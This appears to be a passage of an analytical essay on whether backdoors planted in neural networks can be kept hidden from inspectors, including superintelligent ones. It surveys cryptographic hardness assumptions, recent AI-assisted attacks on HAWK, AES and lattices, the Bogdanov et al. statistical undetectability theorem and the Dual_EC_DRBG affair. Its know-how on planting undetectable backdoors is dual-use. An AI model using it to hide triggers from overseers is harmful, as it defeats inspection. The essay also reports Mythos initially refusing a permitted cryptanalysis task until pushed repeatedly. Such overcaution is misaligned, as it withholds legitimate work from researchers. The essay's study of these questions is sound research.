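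Anja Becker and colleagues derived the figure of 0.292 in 2016 from plausible but unproved assumptions about how the vectors in the list are spread out. Doulgerakis and Laarhoven (2026), in *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells*, proved that a modified sieve achieves it on random lattices. For arbitrary lattices, including very unusual ones, the best proved running time was about 2ⁿ from 2015 until 2026. After several other improvements that year, Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Gaussian Difference Dynamics*, lowered it to about 2 to the power 0.413n. These proofs show that an attack works, but they don't rule out a much faster one.

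### Energy and speed

Physics also limits how many steps an inspector can take. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The table gives the energy for a counter that erases one bit at each step. Testing each key would take many more operations than advancing the counter by one.

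| Values to count through | Minimum energy at 3 K | Time the Sun takes to emit that energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ joules | 26 trillionths of a second |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules | 2.8 × 10²⁰ years |

Landauer's limit does little to protect a 128-bit key, since a one-gigawatt power station would produce enough energy in under four months to count through all the possible keys. The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, and counting through 2²⁵⁶ values would take the output of more than 27 billion stars like it, each shining for ten billion years.

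But the limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can avoid. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in steps that can be run backwards, though this takes extra time and memory. Such a machine has no minimum energy per step, so the figures in the table need not apply to an inspector with a good enough reversible computer.

It would still face limits on speed. Hans Bremermann combined quantum mechanics with relativity to estimate that one kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. A computer with the mass of the Earth that reached Bremermann's limit could count through 2²⁵⁶ values in about two and a half minutes, but it would need about 5 × 10⁷¹ years to count through 2⁵¹². The planter can therefore put the search beyond even this imaginary machine by lengthening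 the key from 256 bits to 512, although no physical limit makes a particular key length safe for ever.

### Quantum search

Lov Grover showed in 1996 how a quantum computer can find the right key among N possibilities in about √N rounds, which is faster than trying keys one at a time. The computer starts with a combination of all the keys in which each has the same amplitude, 1/√N. The chance of observing a key is the square of its amplitude, so measuring at this point would be no better than guessing. In each round, the computer flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average.

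With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The flip changes the correct key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflection about 1/4 then changes −1/2 to 1 and each 1/2 to 0, so the computer finds the correct key with certainty. For large N, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the correct key's amplitude, and the search needs about 0.8√N rounds.

Grover's method reduces the search for a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ trials to about 2⁶⁴ rounds. Doubling the key to 256 bits brings the number back up to about 2¹²⁸. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's if it can only test candidates.

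The rounds also have to run one after another. At a billion rounds per second, a single machine would take about 460 years to find a 128-bit key. A million machines dividing the keys among themselves would be only a thousand times faster, so they would take about five and a half months. They would need more than 10¹⁸ years to find a 256-bit key.

Doubling the key length is enough because Grover's method uses nothing about the problem except whether a candidate is correct. Quantum algorithms that exploit a problem's structure can be much faster, as Peter Shor showed for factoring in 1994. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes Shor's algorithm only a few times slower. Quantum speedups for sieving have been modest by comparison. By 2021, they had lowered the exponent from 0.292 to about 0.257, which a planter can offset by using about 14 per cent more dimensions.

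### Smaller gaps between planter and inspector

These calculations depend on the attacker's work growing exponentially while the planter's work grows slowly. In some cryptography the gap is much smaller. In 1974 Ralph Merkle devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line. One of them writes N puzzles, each of which takes about N steps to solve and contains a serial number and a random key. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces the serial number, and the writer looks up the matching key. Each of them takes about N steps. An eavesdropper who hears the serial number doesn't know which puzzle it came from and must solve about half of them, which takes about N²/2 steps.

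Suppose everyone's computer runs a billion steps per second. With about a billion puzzles, the two people finish in about a second, while the eavesdropper needs about 18 years. If the eavesdropper then gets 2⁶⁰ times more computing power, the other two must use 2³⁰ times as many puzzles to make the attack last 18 years again, and their own work grows from a second to about 34 years. An eavesdropper with that much more computing power therefore defeats the scheme in practice. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme of this type can force the eavesdropper to do much more than the square of the work the other two do.

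Quasi-polynomial attacks, which take about n to the power log n steps, lie between the two cases. The next table shows how far a planter must scale up to offset an inspector with 2⁶⁰ times more computing power, ignoring constants.

| Steps in the best attack | Size at which it takes 2¹²⁸ steps | Size at which it takes 2¹⁸⁸ steps | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power 0.292n | 438 dimensions | 643 dimensions | 1.5 times |
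| n to the power log₂ n | about 2,500 dimensions | about 13,400 dimensions | 5.3 times |
| N² | 2⁶⁴ puzzles | 2⁹⁴ puzzles | about a billion times |

Under the exponential attack, each added dimension lengthens the inspector's work by about 22 per cent. Under the quasi-polynomial attack, a dimension added at n = 2,500 lengthens it by about 1 per cent, and that percentage shrinks further as n grows. The planted-clique backdoor has faced a quasi-polynomial attack from the start. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a quasi-polynomial quantum attack on some structured lattices, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes it.

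A quasi-polynomial attack is consistent with the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, because n to the power log n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. The theorem remains valid, but the planter may no longer have the computing power to use enough dimensions to stop an inspector with far more of it.

### Limits on access

Some protection needs no hardness assumption because it comes from limits on the inspector's access to the model. Suppose a planter picks a random 128-bit string as the only trigger, and the inspector has black-box access. Each failed query rules out one string and reveals nothing about the others. Making 2⁸⁰ queries would take about 38 million years at a billion per second, and the probability of finding the trigger would be 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁴⁸, which is about 1 in 280 trillion. Neither intelligence nor unlimited computing power between queries can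 improve these odds.

The trigger has to be random. Aaronson's example, ROSEBUD456, is a word followed by three digits. With 100,000 words and 1,000 endings, there are only 100 million such triggers, and an inspector who knew how people choose passwords would try the most likely ones first.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector submits ordinary inputs. If it could submit a quantum superposition of inputs, Grover's algorithm would find the trigger in about 2⁶⁴ queries. The company hosting the model can prevent this by accepting only ordinary inputs, and it can also cap the number of queries. Neither limit applies to an inspector with white-box access, which can run its own copy of the model on as many inputs as its hardware allows, or search the weights for the trigger. An AI that studies its own weights has the same access, so only a hardness assumption or a statistical guarantee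 can protect the planter.

The inspector may also have less computing power than the model it inspects. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports a 2025 result that any safety filter using less computing power than the model it guards will always have vulnerabilities.

### The premise that the assumption is true

The view depends on the hardness assumption being true, which nobody has proved. In the Pebblebed essay, Adams associates hardness with settled theorems but also concedes that P ≠ NP is unproved. Some hardness theorems need no unproved assumption. In 1983, J. M. Robson showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can work out who wins at Go under Japanese rules on boards of every size. No comparable theorem exists for computationally undetectable backdoors. Someone who holds the planter's key to a CLWE backdoor can quickly confirm that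 the backdoor is there, so if P = NP, an efficient inspector could find that key. An unconditional proof that the backdoor is undetectable would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

A widely used assumption can turn out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts how hundreds of results about other problems relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026 two papers that drew on AI refuted it with slightly faster algorithms. For a formula with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, the exponent in the running time falls from a multiple of n to a multiple of n/√log n.

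Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the saving to any computation that guesses an answer and then checks it. Searching for a key has this form, so one can no longer assume that trying every key is the best general method. But the saving depends on the total length of the guess and the check, so it would help a key search only if checking a key took hardly more steps than the key has bits, and even then only for extremely long keys.

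The backdoor theorems do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new algorithms have no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of the type it studies bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. But before October 2026, someone who accepted the hypothesis could have used this view's reasoning about backdoors to argue that no superintelligence would ever find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Brunner and colleagues now recommend a weaker hypothesis, which permits the new algorithms but rules out any that take only 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹ steps.

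## The view that hardness assumptions only record failures to break them

Researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, believing it mainly because nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it. The assumptions behind the backdoor proofs have the same kind of support. Nobody has proved any of them, and a reduction only shows that one unproved claim follows from another. At a 2024 panel, the cryptographer Tal Rabin described such assumptions as in some ways a social belief system, in which people trust a problem more the longer it survives (TechTarget, *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*).

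On this view, a hardness assumption summarizes what human researchers have tried so far. A far better mathematician might find an algorithm they missed, and the proof that a backdoor is undetectable would then have a false premise. The proof would still be valid, but whoever planted the backdoor could not rely on its conclusion.

### How thorough the search has been

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, estimates how many people have looked for ways to break these assumptions. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers. Any one branch of post-quantum cryptography, the kind meant to withstand quantum computers, may have only a few hundred. If 300 specialists each spent 2,000 hours a year on a problem for 20 years, they would work 12 million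 hours in total. Ten thousand AI agents working around the clock would match that in 50 days. An agent may achieve much less in an hour than an expert, but the essay argues that AI models will follow up every tedious lead that people skip.

The essay also argues that AI models could be trained to break ciphers. A computer can check whether each attack recovered the key, so no human judge is needed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, depends on a clear signal of this kind and has already produced strong AI programmers and mathematicians. One unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. Trainers can also start with a weakened cipher that the model can only just break, then gradually strengthen it.

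It is clear whether an attack works only when someone has the resources to run it. Many published attacks would take longer than the age of the universe to run, so a judge has to check the argument for them instead. In some of these cases, a formal proof that a computer verifies line by line can provide clear confirmation, but it takes more work than testing whether a key fits.

More mathematical ability might not help equally against every kind of cryptography. AI Frontiers quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who imagines aliens with enough mathematics to break all encryption. Schneier considers public-key cryptography vulnerable to them because it is "all number theory". He finds the collapse of symmetric cryptography, in which both parties share one key, unimaginable because it is "so much nonlinear muddle" and so easy to complicate further. The essay adds that there are a great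 many ways to scramble an input thoroughly, and it would be surprising if tricks existed for undoing every one. Only a few tidy mathematical structures let strangers agree on a secret in public, and an eavesdropper may be able to exploit any structure tidy enough for that.

In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named this possibility Minicrypt, a world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. The signature backdoor could still work there, since a planter can build signatures from a hash function, which scrambles data much as a symmetric cipher does. The CLWE and obfuscation theorems would fail.

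### Schemes that attackers have broken or weakened

The table compares the best attack on several schemes before and after a recent advance. The figures for HAWK-256 and the ciphers AES and LEA come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The figures for the larger HAWK keys come from The Hacker News (2026), and the results on SIKE and McEliece come from AI Frontiers. A gate is one elementary logic operation.

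| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE, smallest version (2022) | Meant to be as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key | About an hour on a PC |
| HAWK-256 (July 2026) | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| HAWK-512 (July 2026) | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 (July 2026) | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |
| AES-128, 7 of its 10 rounds (July 2026) | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | The same messages, but 200 to 800 times less computation |
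| LEA, 13 of its 24 rounds (July 2026) | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop |
| McEliece (August 2026) | Above the security thresholds of NIST, the US standards agency | Below them, on preliminary estimates |

SIKE was a way of agreeing on a key using maps between elliptic curves. Experts had examined it for about a decade, and it had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it without help from AI, using a theorem from 1997. The attack depends on extra information that SIKE published about each secret map so that both parties would arrive at the same key. It does not solve the general problem of finding a map between two curves. No undetectability theorem uses such maps, so the collapse of SIKE matters here only as a precedent, in which an apparently safe scheme became worthless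 because two people noticed that an old theorem applied to it.

HAWK is more relevant to the backdoor proofs because it is a signature scheme. It had survived two rounds of NIST's expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found an unexploited symmetry in its lattice. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would permit an attack, but had left open whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

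The attack lowers the exponents in the table by 28 to 41 per cent, less than the halving of HAWK's key strength that Anthropic describes. HAWK-1024 is now harder to break than HAWK-512 was before the attack, so doubling the key size more than makes up for the loss. The attack still takes exponential time, and it applies only to HAWK.

Under the signature theorem, the planter can choose any secure scheme, so HAWK's weakness does not refute the theorem, though it could have ruined an individual backdoor. Suppose a planter had built a HAWK-256 check into a model early in 2026. An inspector with white-box access could now read the public key from the weights, recover the private key in about 2³⁸ steps and make triggers at will. The planter could not replace the weakened scheme, as a website can, because the inspector would already have the model. The attack would not directly help an inspector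 with only black-box access, because it requires the public key, which is inside the model.

AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher. It scrambles a message by applying the same function ten times, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. The previous best attack on seven rounds builds an enormous table, then looks up each of 256 possible values of one unknown quantity. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attack needs only one lookup. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of its choice, which would take more than a million billion years to collect at a billion a second.

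Mythos at first refused to try. It replied that nothing easy was left to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for new ideas. If human experts respond to a famous cipher in the same way, many attacks were never tried during the years it went unbroken. Mythos took a week to find and develop the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it works.

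The result on LEA, a cipher for small devices, is more dramatic, because an attack that was far beyond any computer now takes an hour. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. These results suggest that Schneier's muddle is easier for a machine to penetrate than for people. But the attacks fall well short of the full ciphers, and designers can add rounds with little loss of speed. Neither the signature backdoor nor the obfuscation theorem depends on AES or LEA in particular. The backdoor needs only one secure one-way function, from any source, and the theorem also needs an assumption unrelated to these ciphers.

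Even a sound one-way function cannot protect a secret that someone can guess. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. According to a post by Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Michael DeBono recovered the title by having two AI models generate plausible titles and hashing each one. This did not weaken the hash function. Someone could find a guessable trigger such as ROSEBUD456 in the same way.

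McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, had withstood attack for nearly fifty years. Its public key is an error-correcting code with its structure disguised, and its private key is that structure. The August attack finds the private key, and AI helped with the proof, according to the paper. No backdoor theorem relies on McEliece. The nearest assumption, one of the four behind the best-supported obfuscator, is that learning parity with noise is hard. It concerns random codes, which have no hidden structure to uncover, so a method of finding McEliece keys does not directly help with them.

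### A refuted hypothesis and a usable attack

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had long conjectured that no method could achieve an exponent below 2. A similar conjecture held that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had found. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

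For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the work, even if the new method has no overheads. Halving the work would require a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. So although the hypothesis is false, nobody's computation is any faster. The reverse is true of HAWK, whose underlying problem still takes exponential time as far as anyone knows, but whose smallest key an ordinary computer could now break.

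No undetectability theorem could depend on either conjecture, because a problem that takes n² steps already counts as easy. The theorems rely on the much coarser claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The October refutations are therefore weak evidence against such claims.

Recent refutations of hardness conjectures are evidence about how far to trust a consensus. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that the 3SUM conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a stronger version of that hypothesis were all refuted within a few weeks. An observer in September who judged each conjecture only by how many years it had survived would have been wrong about all three.

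The field's response also fits this view. The substitute that Brunner and colleagues recommend for the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes from a 1990 paper by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, nine years before the hypothesis it replaces. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails too. Researchers thus adopt a strong claim that no known algorithm contradicts, then switch to a weaker one when someone finds a better algorithm. In this case, however, they had been wrong by only a little, since many of the old results survive with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

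### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on the work of an internal Claude model. One of them describes the quasi-polynomial quantum attack on structured lattices. Until then, designers had chosen key sizes based on attacks that ignore the extra structure. The official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became the NIST standard ML-KEM, stated that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). The statement was true at the time, but it described the state of research rather than a property of lattices.

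ML-KEM uses module lattices, which consist of k components, each with an algebraic symmetry of degree n. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) gives the running time of the new attack as n to the power log n, with the exponent multiplied by a polynomial in k. For fixed k, this grows with n far more slowly than the exponential running time of earlier attacks, but for fixed n, it is exponential in a power of k. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and increases k to reach higher security levels, so the new attack scales badly against it.

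The attack is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. NIST's target for that version is equivalent to about 2¹⁴³ ordinary operations, so the older attacks need far less computation. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, while the standardised lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

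Experts disagreed more about the future than the present. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen and called the findings "a limited signal" of weaknesses to come, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether this will make real keys easier to break. In the post that Tsai quotes, Aaronson argues that much may depend on whether anyone can reduce the work of adding components. These positions are compatible because someone can trust today's keys without trusting the same design for decades.

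The new attack does not affect the CLWE theorem, whose assumption concerns arbitrary lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the other three papers show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, considers all this meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices. CLWE's hardness comes from the same worst-case lattice problems, although CLWE is not itself one of those systems.

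Suppose someone extended the attack to unstructured lattices at the same quasi-polynomial speed. The CLWE theorem would still formally hold, because it assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The statistical backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would be no easier to detect, but the difficulty of finding a trigger depends on lattices. If the network's first layer compresses its input to very few numbers, their proof needs lattice problems to take at least subexponential time, meaning 2 to some fixed power of n, and the attack would refute that assumption. If the first layer keeps enough numbers, the proof needs only polynomial hardness and would still hold.

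Other recent work on lattices also does not break CLWE, for a different reason. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives subexponential algorithms for growing versions of all seven lattice schemes that reached the third round of NIST's competition. The algorithms exploit the small secrets and errors that efficient schemes use. The same researchers had earlier found a subexponential algorithm for unstructured LWE with small errors. But Regev's reduction from worst-case lattice problems requires errors larger than about 2√n, and CLWE has a similar requirement. A planter keeps the guarantee if the noise stays above that level, but may lose it by reducing the noise to make the backdoor more convenient. CIRG mentions another attack, which uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to break structured lattices in slightly less than exponential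 time on ordinary computers.

Two claimed attacks would, if correct, have undermined the assumption behind the CLWE theorem. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, and experts found an error in it eight days later. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) claimed a method that would solve LWE and approximate the shortest vector in any lattice. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then published a theorem ruling out the approach. Simon revised the paper in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their theorem.

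The successful attacks on SIKE, HAWK and module lattices all exploited features that the designers had added for convenience or speed. CLWE has none of these additions, which is a reason to think it safer than its relatives, though attackers may have looked first where there was extra structure to exploit. Even unstructured lattices are regular enough to support public-key encryption, so they are among the systems that Schneier would expect mathematically gifted aliens to break.

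Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 undetectability theorems with Goldwasser, welcomed Anthropic's attempt. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), he calls the attack "very, very theoretical" and says that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts would make it more trustworthy. A cryptographer can accept that a hardness assumption is a summary of failed attacks and still rely on it, provided the strongest available attackers are the ones who failed.

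### The December statement

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had solved previously intractable problems throughout science and engineering. They singled out cryptography as the exception, writing that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic building block, "nor are they expected to."

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so better software would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods. Three days before the announcement, US security agencies had said that AI companies' discoveries affect the security of some current systems but pose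 no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

This makes the July remark only partly out of date. AI models have now made headway in cryptography, by helping to find mathematical flaws in some of what the internet uses. But the remark was about compromising a standardised building block, and whether the models have done that depends on how serious the flaws are. A flaw can be impossible to exploit in practice, like the one in seven-round AES, or it can break a scheme completely, like the one in SIKE. The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much work an attack took before the findings or takes now, so outsiders cannot tell where in that range the new flaws fall.

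The statement does not supersede what Bogdanov and colleagues say about their own assumptions. ML-KEM relies on structured lattices, which are a special case of lattices in general, so a practical attack on all lattices would also break it. The findings do not affect ML-KEM, so they cannot include such an attack. The same reasoning applies to hash functions, because SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds signatures from hash functions alone. The findings would not affect a signature backdoor that used SLH-DSA. This covers only what the two companies' models have found so far. A more capable system might find more, and the July argument that cryptography is an exception to the general progress of neural networks is no longer a reason to expect otherwise.

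Other choices would leave a planter exposed. The companies and the government both responded to the findings by urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST is also reassessing how long quantum-vulnerable algorithms can still give adequate protection. Both responses suggest, but do not establish, that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves. If so, an inspector who can read the weights might be able to recover the private key of a signature backdoor built on the affected method.

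The obfuscation theorem could also be at risk, because the best-supported obfuscator relies on elliptic-curve groups with pairings. Most elliptic-curve keys are protected by the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. A general method for computing them would also break the groups the obfuscator uses, whatever machine it ran on, but a weakness confined to factoring would not obviously do so.

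## The view that some backdoors stay hidden from an unlimited inspector

A better lattice algorithm helps an inspector only if the model contains evidence that a backdoor was planted. On a third view, some backdoored models contain almost no such evidence, so the inspector's ability makes almost no difference. The main support for this view is a theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026. The theorem limits detection by any inspector, and that limit would hold even if every hardness assumption failed.

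### Three conditions on the network

The theorem covers networks in which data pass through the layers in one direction and which meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a grid of random weights to produce m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The weights come from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that nearby points stay near each other and distant points stay apart.
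3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

Random compression is an established way to shrink data because it approximately preserves the distances between data points. Some researchers also limit how far a network can stretch distances, to make the network harder to fool.

The planter's key is a pattern of n entries, each +1 or −1. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the first layer has m = 100 outputs. In an honest network, adding such a pattern to an input typically shifts each of these outputs by about 1,000, the square root of n. In a planted network, the weights almost cancel along the planter's pattern, so the shift is smaller by a factor of about 2 to the power n/m, which here is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. The later layers cannot magnify this tiny difference much, so the network gives almost the same output for two different inputs.

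The planter can do this to any input. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient outsider can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The backdoor's strength, which compares the outsider's best result with the planter's, also grows as 2 to the power n/m. The theorem divides this by √(nm), leaving about 10³⁰⁰⁶ in the example, and by a factor for any distortion in the later layers.

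### The best possible test

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between planted and honest networks at this size, √(m/n), is 0.01, so even the best possible inspector is right about 50.5 per cent of the time.

The advantage is small because honest networks contain patterns like the planter's by chance. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Suppose a random pattern has a 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of canceling as well as the planter's on any one of the 100 outputs. Its chance of doing so on all 100 is then 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰, so an honest first layer contains on average 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10³⁰.

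Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a first layer with 1 per cent more patterns than average is 1 per cent more likely to come from a planter than from an honest supplier, if both were equally likely beforehand. An unlimited inspector's best test is therefore to count the patterns and answer "backdoored" when the count is above average. This test does little better than guessing, because the count varies by only about 1 per cent among honest layers. The inspector could not identify the planted pattern either, because each of the 10³⁰ patterns is equally likely to be the planter's.

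A test that needs much less computation does nearly as well. The first layer has 100 million weights, and in an honest network their squares add up to 100 million on average, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. Planting a backdoor removes almost all the variation along one direction, which lowers the average sum by about 100. An inspector who answers "backdoored" when the sum is below 99,999,950 gains about 0.3 percentage points. An ordinary computer can run this test in seconds, and unlimited computing power could improve the result by at most a logarithmic factor, again ignoring constants.

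### Batches of models

An inspector with many models from one supplier can combine the evidence from them. Adding up the distances gives no useful limit for a hundred models, but Bogdanov and colleagues also bound the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergences of independent models add up, and the inspector's advantage is at most the square root of half the total. One model contributes about m/n, or 0.0001, so a hundred contribute 0.01, which limits the advantage to about 0.07. The limit becomes too loose to protect the planter only at around n/m models, or 10,000.

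The next table shows the sum-of-squares test applied to a batch in which either every model is honest or every model has its own planted pattern.

| Models in the batch | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 100 | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 87% |
| 216,000 | 95% |

Few suppliers train 216,000 separate networks. Copies don't help the inspector, because a million copies of one network share a single first layer.

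The planter must choose a new pattern for each network. If 10,000 networks shared one pattern, their first layers would contain a million rows of weights, all almost perpendicular to the same direction in a million-dimensional space, and ordinary linear algebra would find that direction. An unlimited inspector would need only two networks, because two honest first layers would almost certainly have no such pattern in common.

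### What possession of a pattern proves

The planter's exclusive ability to find patterns depends on lattice problems being hard, because a good enough lattice algorithm would let outsiders find their own. The limit on detection does not depend on that assumption.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the backdoor could be used legitimately, to prove who trained a network. The trainer reveals the pattern, and anyone can check it by running the network on two inputs and comparing the outputs. The proof is convincing only because nobody else could have found a pattern.

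A pattern's value as evidence therefore depends on who has it. If a bank catches a supplier using one, and the supplier has only ordinary computers, the supplier very probably planted it. If a superintelligent inspector finds a pattern by studying the same network, the bank learns nothing about the supplier. Once such an inspector exists, even catching the supplier using a pattern becomes doubtful evidence, since the supplier might have bought the pattern from the inspector.

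### The two points of Dual_EC_DRBG

A similar question arose over Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and NIST standardised in 2006. Software uses some of the numbers from such a generator as secret keys and sends others over the internet unencrypted.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it uses a secret number s to compute sQ, which gives its output, and sP, which gives the next secret number. Some number d satisfies P = dQ. An attacker who knows d and sees one output can try the 65,536 possibilities for the few bits that the generator withholds. Multiplying the right candidate by d turns sQ into sP, which gives the next secret number and so all later outputs.

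Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007) that the number d always exists. They did not know how the designers chose Q, so they could not say whether the designers knew d. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

A superintelligent inspector that computed d could predict the generator's output, but it could not show that the designers had ever known d. A designer who picks d at random and derives Q from it produces exactly the same distribution of points (total variation distance zero) as one who picks Q at random and never learns d. The points therefore contain even less evidence than the weights of a planted network. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, call d a skeleton key that is mathematically guaranteed to exist, and add that an honest designer would not have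 kept it.

NIST at first left the generator in its standard, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. The evidence about intent came from documents. In a 2004 email, Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, told a NIST colleague that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a different way of generating Q that would have made the private key much harder to know. In 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness.

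The key was still not public by 2015. To test the attack, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several colleagues replaced the points in widely used software with points whose key they knew. A small cluster of computers recovered the generator's secret state in under three seconds when attacking one software library.

A superintelligent inspector could likewise search a supplier's records for evidence of intent, which the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues does nothing to prevent.

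### Disarming without detecting

People could have made Dual_EC_DRBG safe without finding out what the NSA knew. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each use of the generator, which would have made any existing key useless. NIST's standard included a method for users to generate their own points, but NIST advised them not to and denied government certification to those who did.

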